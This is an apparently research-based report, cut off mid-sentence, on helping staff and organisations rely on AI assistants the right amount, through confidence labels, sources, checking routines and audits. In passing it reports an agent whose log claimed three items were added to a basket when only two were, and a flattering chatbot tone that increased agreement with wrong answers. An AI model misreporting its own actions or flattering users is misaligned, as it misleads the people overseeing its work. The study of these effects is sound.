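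Some managers have reason to be wary of work done with AI. In an April 2026 survey of more than 2,000 American workers by the research company Founder Reports, 57% of managers said they had fixed or redone work by colleagues who relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38% of staff who don't manage anyone. The Miami Herald reported the figures in *Managers are fixing AI's mistakes more than anyone else, new survey finds*. But managers see more people's work, so they would report more of these cases even if they were no stricter.

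Managers may also hold AI to a higher standard than people. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, told Lichtenberg that if AI is wrong 1% of the time and a person 10%, everyone focuses on the AI's mistake. Adika sells AI software, so he has an interest in making this claim, and he offered no measurements. But if he is right, a worker could cut her errors from 100 in a thousand answers to 10 by using AI and still come under more suspicion. She might respond by ignoring good suggestions, or by using them without telling anyone.

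Concealment can also make managers' distrust worse. Suppose a team uses AI for 100 reports, 10 of which contain errors. Staff admit to using AI for only 20 reports, all of them sound, but obvious signs such as an invented reference give away eight of the faulty ones. The manager therefore knows of 28 reports written with AI, and eight of them (29%) are faulty, although the true rate is 10%. If she reacts by criticising people who use AI, staff have even less reason to admit it. Staff who hide their AI use also can't easily ask a colleague to check the assistant's figures without revealing where the figures came from.

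## Do confidence statements, warnings and sources help users rely on the right answers?

Most companies can't change how a supplier trained their assistant, but they can often change what staff see on the screen, for example by adding a warning, a confidence label or a link to the policy. If people accept fewer wrong answers after such a change, they may only have become more suspicious, not better at telling which answers are wrong. For instance, a new warning might make the reviewer of the 100 drafts reject a tenth of the ones she used to accept, right and wrong alike. Her over-reliance rate would fall from 80% to 72%, but she would also reject eight more right drafts, raising her under-reliance rate from 6% to 15%.

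A good feature has to pass a stricter test: people should accept fewer wrong answers and still accept as many right ones. (A feature that fails may still be worth having where a missed error costs far more than a needless rewrite.)

### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a withheld answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three features on 400 online participants. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, a preference-tuned model from 2024, and answered again. Half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

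One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it. A third saw red and pink highlights on words that the model had given a low probability. The fourth read an argument that supported an answer without stating it.

When people's first answer to a logic question differed from plain advice, they switched to the advice 66% of the time if it was right and 56% if it was wrong. With highlighting, the figures were 52% and 38%, and with the answer withheld, 58% and 37%. Both features clearly reduced over-reliance. People also seemed to follow less of the good advice, though those drops could be due to chance. Taken at face value, highlighting kept 18 in 100 people from switching to wrong advice and 14 in 100 from switching to right advice. It would then improve accuracy only if more than 14 / (14 + 18), or 44%, of the advice people disagreed with was wrong.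 For the withheld answer, the threshold is 30%. Even these thresholds are too low, because someone who resists wrong advice may still keep a wrong answer of their own.

Highlighting may also mark a choice of words instead of a doubtful fact, since a word can have a low probability when the model has several ways to phrase the same thing, such as "buy" and "purchase".

The disclaimer did best, with people who saw it switching to right advice 71% of the time and to wrong advice 44% of the time. Neither rate was clearly different from the rate without the disclaimer, but the ratio between them rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This result could easily be luck, because Bo and colleagues tested twelve such ratios across the two tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jar task. Participants also saw the disclaimer only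 four times. An agent who handles fifty chats a day would see it 250 times a week, and the researchers expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

An assistant can also express doubt within its answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Most also saw answers that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, half of which were wrong. For one group, a random half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal phrases instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

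People who saw only confident AI answers got 63.9% of the questions right. Adding first-person expressions of doubt to the answers raised this to 72.8%. Impersonal expressions of doubt raised it to 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement. People without the AI got 74.2%, so first-person doubt undid most of the harm from a system that was wrong half the time.

In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. These effects would improve overall accuracy if half the AI's answers were wrong. If 85% were right, random hedges with the same effects would make about 1.3 more of people's answers right in every hundred (0.15 × 8.4) but about 2.6 more wrong (0.85 × 3.0). However, the small loss on right answers is uncertain, and the first-person group as a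 whole did no worse on them than people who never saw a hedge.

First-person doubt also made people less keen to use the system (2.91 versus 3.25 on a five-point scale). This gives suppliers some commercial reason to avoid expressing doubt this way, in addition to the raters' preference for assertive answers.

The exact wording of a confidence statement seems to matter a lot. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. Still, few developers would expect a 32-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident".

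Labels outside the text had much less effect in a newer and larger experiment. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some versions carried a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or icons with a sentence about how far sources agreed. Across the confidence indicators, low confidence reduced people's ratings of the answer's accuracy by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Participants rated the answer but were never asked to act on it, so the experiment can't show whether a label would change reliance.

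People disagree about what "85% confident" means, which may be part of the trouble with confidence statements. In Warren and colleagues' eight interviews, some people took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

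### Doubt has to fall on the wrong answers

Treating an answer without a hedge as safe would be harmless if the assistant sounded confident only when it was right. Suppose 15 of the 100 drafts are wrong, the assistant hedges 20, and the reviewer checks only those 20. If 12 of the hedged drafts are wrong, she finds 12 errors. If the assistant hedges at random, she finds about 3 for the same work, and she may assume the other 12 or so wrong drafts are safe because they have no hedge.

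Models have some information about which of their answers are doubtful, but their text conveys little of it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read models' answers and estimate the chance that each was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. Their internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75 to 78% of the time. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

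Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Across the three models, people ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the briefest version, a difference too small to matter. An assistant that answers an expenses question in three paragraphs may therefore seem more reliable than one that answers in a line, even if the extra text doesn't help the employee catch mistakes.

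Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, using only the trials in which the two happened to match. People's estimates became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. Few participants knew the subjects, so when they rejected the model's answer, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Well-placed doubt could help an office worker more, because she can look up the policy or ask finance if she has time.

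### Explanations, sources and the cost of checking

Earlier research on explainable AI, which Bo and colleagues draw on, found that people don't engage with an explanation if working through it is harder than doing the task themselves. On this account, an explanation or citation helps when it makes checking the answer quicker and easier than solving the problem from scratch. Otherwise, people will tend to judge it by how it reads, and it may persuade them without helping them check the answer.

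Suppose an AI assistant drafts a reply refusing a refund for opened headphones. The support agent would need four minutes to find the rule in the returns policy. If the draft includes the relevant sentence and a link to the page, she can check it in twenty seconds and probably will. But an analyst who receives a sales forecast with four paragraphs about seasonal demand would have to rebuild the forecast to test the reasoning, so she is more likely to decide that it sounds sensible.

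An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) fits this account. The team included the lead researcher of the medical study and two of the same colleagues. The researchers asked 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw a chatbot's answer, sometimes with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, or both. The researchers had generated the explanations with GPT-4o in 2024 and taken the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

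When answers came without an explanation or links, people agreed with right answers 67.2% of the time and with wrong ones 78.2% of the time. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised both figures, to 78.2% and 82.8%. Adding only links raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. The increase for right answers was not statistically significant on its own, but the links clearly affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently. Of all these features, links come closest to helping users rely on the right answers.

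Readers can't tell whether lungs are 83% water from an explanation that only states the figure. They could easily check whether an explanation contradicted itself, however, and three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted the answers with contradictory explanations less often. Better assistants will give readers fewer contradictions to notice, even when the answers are wrong. Wen and colleagues found that preference tuning made a model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

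### Do people open the links?

In the factual-question experiment, people clicked on a source in 22 to 28% of the tasks that offered sources. In the 2023 medical study, they clicked on at least one link for 31 to 35% of answers, but reported basing 64 to 72% of their answers on their own reading of the linked sources. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. A company that asks its staff whether they check sources could therefore get about twice the true figure.

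Links can also persuade people who never open them. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that simply having sources made an answer more credible. When links appeared without an explanation, agreement with wrong answers fell by 10 points, and people clicked a link in 28% of those answers. If only people who clicked changed their minds, more than a third of them did. If the links also made others more likely to agree, the share of clickers who changed their minds was higher.

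The experiment probably overstates how useful links would be inside a company. Its sources were real and mostly accurate, and the chatbot had not based its answer on them, so a reader who opened one could find the mistake. If an internal assistant summarises the superseded travel policy, its link will lead to a document with the same wrong limit.

Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they might skip the sources when in a hurry and preferred to see an excerpt beside the answer. This would make answers easier to check, provided that software copies the excerpt directly from the document, because a model that writes its own quotations can invent them. Showing the document's date would also help users spot policies that have since been replaced.

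### A friendlier chatbot

Tone can change reliance too. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model and the newest in these experiments. Its first answer was wrong half the time. The chatbot used a neutral tone with some participants. With others, it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

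The chatbot's warmth had no measurable effect on whether people checked its answers. That depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 opened a non-AI web page for every question and 63 opened none, and those who trusted chatbots more checked less. Links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages participants visited. The experiment put a web search button beside each question, so people who wanted to check may have preferred their own search.

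When the chatbot was wrong, however, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it, which would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to 67%. The effect was significant only for wrong answers, as Yazan and colleagues stress. But warmth increased the odds of agreeing with right answers by nearly as much (a factor of 1.9, p = 0.057), so it probably makes people more likely to agree in general instead of specifically hiding errors. Warmth also didn't significantly reduce people's accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. The finding is therefore tentative, but a company loses little by instructing its internal assistant to leave out compliments.

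### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs require people to think before they can use AI advice, for example by answering first, waiting, or working out the recommendation themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021, before ChatGPT, that such designs can reduce over-reliance.

In the GPT-4o experiment, withholding the answer reduced switches to wrong advice on the logic questions from 56% to 37%. In the jar task, participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many didn't. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and people spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as those who were shown the answer. They also rated the advice as less helpful.

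Everyone in that experiment, including the group with no added feature, answered before seeing the advice. The study therefore can't show how much answering first helps, but it does show that answering first isn't enough, because people still gave up their own answers for wrong advice more than half the time.

Forcing also takes up time the assistant is meant to save. An agent who has to write her own reply before she sees the draft hardly needs the draft. A lighter version would ask her only to choose between a refund, a replacement and neither before the draft appears. It would apply only to refund tickets, which had 13 of the 15 errors in the earlier example. If her choice differed from the draft, she would have a reason to open the policy. None of these experiments tested this design.

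### Comparing the features

| What changes | Evidence | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disclaimer | Bo and colleagues, logic questions, GPT-4o | Down 12 points, borderline | Down 5 points, not significant |
| Uncertain words highlighted | Same experiment | Down 18 points | Up 14 points, not significant |
| Answer withheld | Same experiment | Down 19 points | Up 8 points, not significant; clear rise on one measure for the jars |
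| First-person doubt, placed at random | Kim and colleagues, medical questions, Copilot from 2023 | Down 8 points, exploratory | Up 3 points, exploratory |
| High or low confidence label | Warren and colleagues, prepared screenshots, 2025 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 | No gain in final accuracy | No gain in final accuracy |
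| Explanation | Kim and colleagues, factual questions, GPT-4o | Up 5 points | Down 11 points |
| Links to sources | Same experiment | Down 10 points | Down 6 points, not significant alone |
| Explanation and links | Same experiment | Down 1 point | Down 13 points |
| Warm tone | Yazan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Up, odds roughly doubled | Down by a similar amount, not significant |

The best feature depends on how often the assistant is right. The factual questions had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer got the right one. With an assistant that was right half the time, as in the experiment, people got about 45% of questions right with a bare answer, 48% with an explanation, 53% with links and 52% with both. If they behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 85% of the time, the figures would be 60%, 69%, 67% and 71%. Explanations would then do better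 than links because, although they lead people to accept more wrong answers, they also lead people to accept more right ones, and far more of the answers would be right. All four figures are well below the 85% that someone would get by accepting every answer, because participants rejected between a fifth and a third of the right answers.

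## How much should be checked, and by what method?

People can quickly judge whether an answer sounds right, but the experiments on explanations and links suggest that when the assistant is accurate, people who do only this would do better to accept every answer. A real check compares the answer with something outside it, such as the policy itself or a fresh calculation. That takes time, so workers have to choose which answers to check.

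### When a check pays for itself

A check is useful only if the answer is wrong, the check finds the error, and fixing it avoids a loss. Write $p$ for the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ for the chance that the check finds the error, $L$ for the loss avoided and $c$ for the cost of checking. Checking pays when

$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

The rule assumes that the worker can fix any error at no cost and never changes a correct answer. The three invented cases below illustrate the rule, assuming that a minute of a support agent's time costs about 40p and three hours of an analyst's time costs £180.

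| Case | $p$ | $d$ | $L$ | Expected saving | $c$ | Check? | Break-even $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund reply | 5% | 0.8 | £40 | £1.60 | £0.40 | Yes | 1.25% |
| Routine greeting | 1% | 0.8 | £2 | Under £0.02 | £0.40 | No | 25% |
| Market analysis | 20% | 0.6 | £20,000 | £2,400 | £180 | Yes | 1.5% |

Workers rarely know the error rate $p$, but they only need to judge whether it is above $c/(dL)$, the rate in the last column. Above that rate, checking is worthwhile. Nobody thinks that one greeting in four is wrong, so the agent can skip checking greetings. She should check refund replies unless she has good evidence that fewer than one in 80 is wrong.

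Good evidence takes time to collect. Her check misses a fifth of errors, so she would need to check about 300 replies without finding an error to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1.25%, which she might manage in a few weeks. An analyst would need about 330 clean market analyses, which would take nearly 14 years at two a month, so for work like the analyst's it is more practical to check every time.

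The assumption about false alarms can change the result. If the agent wrongly changes 5% of the correct refund replies, and each of those mistakes also costs £40, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.05 × £40 = £1.90 per reply, which is more than the £1.60 she saves by catching errors. If she isn't sure that a draft is wrong, she should look up the rule before changing the draft.

If every refund reply looks equally likely to be wrong, the rule implies checking all of them or none. Checking only some requires a sign that separates risky answers from safe ones. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI tools in regulated firms, estimated how much output people have to review to keep errors within a set limit. They had to review all of it when the tool gave no sign of its confidence. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit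 in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify its own work reduced the share to 44%, but this took 2.3 times as long and errors exceeded the limit.

A second check is worth less than the first, and how much less depends on whether it finds errors the first one missed. In the market analysis, the first check reduces the chance of a remaining error from 20% to 8%. A second check that finds 60% of the remaining errors saves another £960 (0.08 × 0.6 × £20,000). It saves nothing if it can only find errors that the first would also have found.

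### Checks that start outside the answer

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom said they checked AI output, for example by comparing it with other online resources. The survey doesn't show which methods catch errors. The methods below are ordered roughly from most to least independent of the assistant.

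Workers can check a draft by forming their own view before they read it. A support agent can decide whether the customer is due a refund, and an analyst can write down the sales figure she expects and the topics the report should cover. A mismatch shows where to look, and the analyst's list may reveal an omission that she wouldn't find by rereading the report. This helps little if the worker doesn't know the subject, and a mistaken first view can lead a worker to reject a correct answer.

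The experiments on making people think first suggest that this can reduce over-reliance but doesn't remove it. Reading order also matters. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four Amazon products after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, in either order. The summary shifted attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when read first, but only 0.4 when read after the reviews. The reviews had a similar influence either way. Participants generally said the reviews were more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more. The experiment measured opinions about cameras and bin bags, not errors caught, but it gives an analyst some reason to read a few of the forty contracts before the summary.

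**Opening the original document** catches invented sources, misquotations and exceptions that the assistant left out. Links to sources reduced over-reliance in the factual-question experiment, though many people never opened them. An explanation written by the assistant is a poor substitute. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-extracted data using full source texts, retrieved passages or AI explanations. The explanations let people decide quickly but made them less likely to notice errors.

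The document may also be wrong, like the superseded travel policy. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested Gemini Deep Research, a Google agent that searches for sources and writes reports, by giving it misleading documents. The agent adopted the false conclusion 54% of the time when the source had high authority and 8% of the time when it had low authority. A worker who opens a policy therefore also needs to check its date, which country it covers and who maintains it.

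Redoing a calculation catches wrong sums, filters and formulas. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) observed 22 analysts, some of whom repeated the AI's operations in the data tables and compared the results. Others found problems just by looking closely at the tables. These observations don't show how many errors the analysts caught.

Recomputing a total from the same inputs repeats any mistake in those inputs. To catch something like the missing regional file, the analyst can compare the total with an outside figure, such as the billing system's count of 12,000 customers. People are also drawn to checking sums because sums have clear answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants often checked the arithmetic and missed an error in another part of the work.

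### Going through the answer claim by claim

It helps to check an answer one claim at a time, because one wrong date is easy to miss in a paragraph that is otherwise right. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives this as the reason its software splits an answer into separate claims and tests each against the source. A person can do the same but will still miss anything the assistant left out, because the claims all come from its answer.

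Splitting an answer into separate items may not be enough to make people check each one. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving a proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. One group could accept the whole list at once, and 32% did. A second group had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and 31% still accepted all eight. A third group also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Among the 129 students in the second and third groups, those who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who didn't. The two groups accepted similar shares of the sound suggestions (86% with reasons and 81% without).

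Among students who didn't accept everything, writing reasons raised the median time from about two minutes to five, or about 22 extra seconds per suggestion. At £24 an hour, that costs about 15p. If 5% of suggestions are wrong and writing a reason prevents 24% of those from being accepted, the extra time pays for itself when a mistake costs more than about £12.

Many of the students' reasons were thin, such as "it's reasonable". Some accepted a made-up theory with fictitious references because more evidence seemed like a good thing. The students were better at explaining what was wrong with a faulty inference, which they could see on the page without having to look it up as they would a reference.

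*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) advises students to verify every reference that a model generates, but to check only a 25% sample of data that a tool has extracted from documents it holds. The 25% figure is teaching advice and has not been tested as a threshold. If four of 400 contract summaries are wrong, a random quarter has about a 68% chance of including at least one of them, and includes one on average. Checking a sample helps an analyst decide whether to check the whole batch, but leaves most of the errors uncorrected.

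### Asking a colleague or another model

A worker can check an answer with a colleague, who may know that the policy changed last month or that the finance team never approves a certain kind of claim. The colleague adds little if she knows no more than the worker or got her answer from the same assistant.

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model. Always showing a second opinion reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and accuracy didn't clearly change. The effects were similar whether the researchers attributed the opinion to a person or to another AI. The second opinions often disagreed with the AI even when it was right.

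In the third experiment, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on the AI's wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. The result is tentative because these people chose to ask. It supports asking a colleague about doubtful answers rather than about every answer. It is probably also better to ask the colleague the question before mentioning what the assistant said.

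A different model can check an assistant's work quickly and cheaply, and its mistakes are at least partly different. Asking the same assistant again is a weaker check because it has the same gaps in its knowledge. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%.

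That combination didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model. Even the best pairing missed more than 40% of the errors.

Comparing answers from different models can miss errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Song reports that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Asking one model the same question repeatedly can also miss errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed hard science questions that GPT-4.1 had answered 50 times each. When at least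 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Suppose two models each answer 85 of 100 questions correctly. They give the same wrong answer to seven questions, and each gets another eight wrong that the other gets right. They agree on 84 questions and are wrong on seven of those, so agreement lowers the chance of an error from 15% to 8%. They disagree on the other 16, and the first model is wrong on eight of those, so disagreement raises its chance of an error to 50%. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) draws the same conclusion from testing many models on the same software tasks, and recommends using stronger evidence to settle disagreements.

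### Routines for three settings

For a reply to a customer, the agent has about a minute:

1. Read the customer's message and choose a remedy before reading the draft.
2. Send greetings and acknowledgements without further checks.
3. Compare every amount, date and promise with the order and the policy.
4. If something can't be confirmed, leave the promise out or ask a colleague.

For an answer on company policy, the employee usually has longer but knows less:

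1. Open the document and check its date, the country it covers and any exceptions near the quoted passage.
2. If the answer affects pay, leave or a contract, ask the team responsible for the policy.
3. Keep the link and the team's reply in case somebody later disputes the claim.

For an analysis that will inform a decision, the checks should start before the assistant does:

1. Write down the expected result and what finding would change the decision.
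2. Count the files, rows and dates that went into the analysis.
3. Recompute the main figures, using an outside total where one exists.
4. Open every source that supports the conclusion.
5. Ask a colleague to examine the weakest assumption, and a different model to look for errors.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these routines as a whole. The evidence for their parts is uneven.

| Advice | What it rests on |
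|---|---|
| Form a view before reading the answer | Experiments, mostly with short puzzles and questions |
| Read source material before a summary | One experiment on opinions about products |
| Open the sources | Experiments with factual questions |
| Give a reason for accepting each suggestion | One experiment with students |
| Ask a colleague when in doubt | Experiments with film reviews, tentative result |
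| Add a review by a different model | One test with planted errors and no human reviewers |
| Recompute figures | Observation of analysts, no measured catch rate |
| Check a policy's date, country and exceptions | Judgement |
| Count the inputs | Judgement |
| Verify all references but only a sample of extracted data | Judgement |

### When an agent did the work

An agent that has spent half an hour searching websites and filling in a spreadsheet leaves a long record, and reading all of it can take longer than doing the task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check such work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, people asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and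 only three people noticed.

The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised wrong results 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of the steps, and 65% of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between versions, so the gap is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong result often said that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread one page.

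The final study built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface. People found errors faster but were barely more accurate, judging 37 of 48 results correctly, compared with 35 of 48 with the old interface. When they accepted a wrong result, they were more confident in it (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6). A row of green ticks may have reassured them, even though the ticks only reflected the agent's own account of what it had done.

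*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) likewise found that showing intermediate steps could help on hard tasks with misleading advice, but could also make people rely on the AI more. Someone checking an agent's work should therefore look for particular things besides the final report:

- the original request, compared with what the agent delivered
- assumptions it made without asking, such as an estimated price
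- anything it searched for and didn't find, or couldn't open
- the sources it used, and obvious ones it ignored
- the actual result, such as the shopping basket or the saved file, because the agent's log may be wrong

In the first study, one agent's log recorded that three items had been added to a basket when only two had, and the participant read the log and believed it.

### When nobody can know the right answer in time

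Some recommendations have no answer to look up. If an assistant advises a company to open a shop in Leeds, it may take two years to find out how the shop does, and nobody will know what would have happened without it. The analyst can't estimate $p$ for the recommendation, but she can check what it depends on.

Suppose the assistant expects 10,000 customers a year, a profit of £30 from each before the shop's running costs, and running costs of £240,000. The shop would then make £60,000 a year. The premises are that these customers exist and will spend as much as customers elsewhere. The data are whatever the 10,000 and the £30 came from, perhaps a shop in a busier city. To test sensitivity, the user changes each number alone, then both together. The shop's profit disappears if customers fall to 8,000, if the profit from each falls to £24, or if both figures fall by about 11%, which is a small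 error for a forecast. Checking those two numbers is a better use of her time than checking the ten pages of reasoning around them.

The manager can also test whether the recommendation is stable. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, asked seven models 100 questions that each had two options and no readily verifiable answer. They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, asked which option was worse instead of better, and made the context narrower or broader. A recommendation that flips when only the wording changes has little support. If it flips when the context is narrowed, for example to a shop near the university, the manager knows which detail she needs to settle first.

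GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models tested, failed the repetition or rewording tests on 25 of the 100 questions. Stated confidence did not always predict whether an answer would stay the same. Asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, two models reported 100% confidence, then changed their answers when the question was repeated or reworded.

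A recommendation can pass the tests and still be wrong. Vardi and Sedoc found that people tended to agree more on questions where the models' answers were stable, but people can agree on a mistake. They also warn that a model that keeps its answer regardless of the evidence could pass every test. The fashionable business advice described earlier might well pass too, so the analyst should add a case where the advice ought to change, such as a town with half the customers and twice the rent. If the assistant still recommends opening the shop, she learned little about Leeds from its first recommendation.

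How much to check depends on what a mistake would cost and how easily the company could reverse it. A three-month lease on a market stall would reduce the possible loss and produce real sales figures, which further questioning cannot provide.

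## How can an organisation tell whether its staff trust an assistant the right amount?

A company can easily measure how often staff use an assistant's suggestions, how much staff like them and how much time they save. All three figures can rise while staff accept more mistakes. For example, a support agent who stops reading drafts before she sends them will use more suggestions and finish more chats per hour.

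Satisfaction scores measure roughly what preference tuning already rewards. At Taobao, customer ratings rose while repeat contacts stayed flat. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers of an AI agent. Their ratings were only weakly related to whether an automatic check found the order or booking in the correct state. The researchers attribute this to the check missing what customers care about, but it also means that a good rating is weak evidence that the agent did the job properly.

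The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides, the cases where a person rejects or changes the AI's output. But override rates, like adherence rates, don't show which outputs were wrong.

### Which records to keep

To measure reliance, a company needs to know what the assistant suggested in each case, what the worker did with the suggestion, and whether the suggestion was right. Chat software can store the first two. It should also keep the final text, because a worker who edits a draft may fix an error, miss it or add a new one. The record needs to include the model version and the policy in force that day, since a reply that was correct in March may look wrong to someone who grades it in June.

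A company needs a different record for forecasts, because an analyst rarely accepts or rejects a number outright. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a measure called weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her own estimate towards the advice. If an analyst expects sales of 1,000 units, the assistant forecasts 1,400 and she reports 1,300, she has moved 300 of the 400 units between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.75. That is too high if her own forecasts are usually better than the assistant's, and possibly too low if they are much worse. The company can only calculate the weight if she writes down her estimate before she sees the assistant's.

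### Auditing real drafts

Nobody at the company knows whether most drafts were right, so experts have to grade a sample:

1. Divide the work into tasks that staff would recognise, and pick cases at random from each. A sample of complaints would leave out the errors that nobody noticed.
2. Give the drafts to people who know the rules, and hide what the worker did. A grader who can see that a colleague sent the draft may be more inclined to pass it.
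3. Have a second expert check every draft that the first one marked wrong.
4. Match the grades to the workers' decisions, then compute the over-reliance and under-reliance rates for each task.

An invented audit of a support team might produce these results:

| | Delivery replies | Refund replies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts graded | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong drafts | 6 (2%) | 45 (15%) |
| Wrong drafts that staff accepted | 5 of 6 (83%) | 27 of 45 (60%) |
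| Right drafts that staff rejected | 30 of 294 (10%) | 13 of 255 (5%) |

Staff accepted 269 of the 300 delivery drafts and 269 of the 300 refund drafts, so a usage report would show no difference between the two tasks. But the assistant was right on 98% of delivery drafts and only 85% of refund drafts. Staff relied on it too little for deliveries, where they rejected 30 good drafts and caught one error, and too much for refunds, where they accepted 27 drafts with errors.

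The third step matters most when errors are rare. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of the 294 correct delivery drafts, she adds about six false errors to the six real ones. Half of the drafts counted as missed errors could then be good replies.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the experts had found no errors at all in the 300 delivery drafts. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be

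$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

The company could therefore be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives this upper limit approximately, so 30 clean drafts would only put the rate below about 10%. Even 1% may be a lot, because a company that sends 50,000 delivery replies a month could send up to 500 wrong ones if nobody caught them.

A sample large enough to measure the assistant's error rate may be far too small to measure how well staff catch errors. The 83% for delivery replies is based on six wrong drafts, and the true figure could plausibly be anything from about 40% to nearly 100%. The experts would have to grade about 2,250 delivery drafts to find as many wrong ones as they found among the refund drafts.

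### Planting errors on purpose

An organisation can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by placing known ones, called seeded errors, among the assistant's outputs. Making wrong drafts is much quicker than finding them. The MIT Industrial Performance Center (2026) suggests random seeded errors as one way to hold workers accountable, because AI lets people produce impressive-looking work without understanding it.

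If a company plants 40 errors and reviewers catch 26, the catch rate is 65%. The usual approximation for the 95% range is

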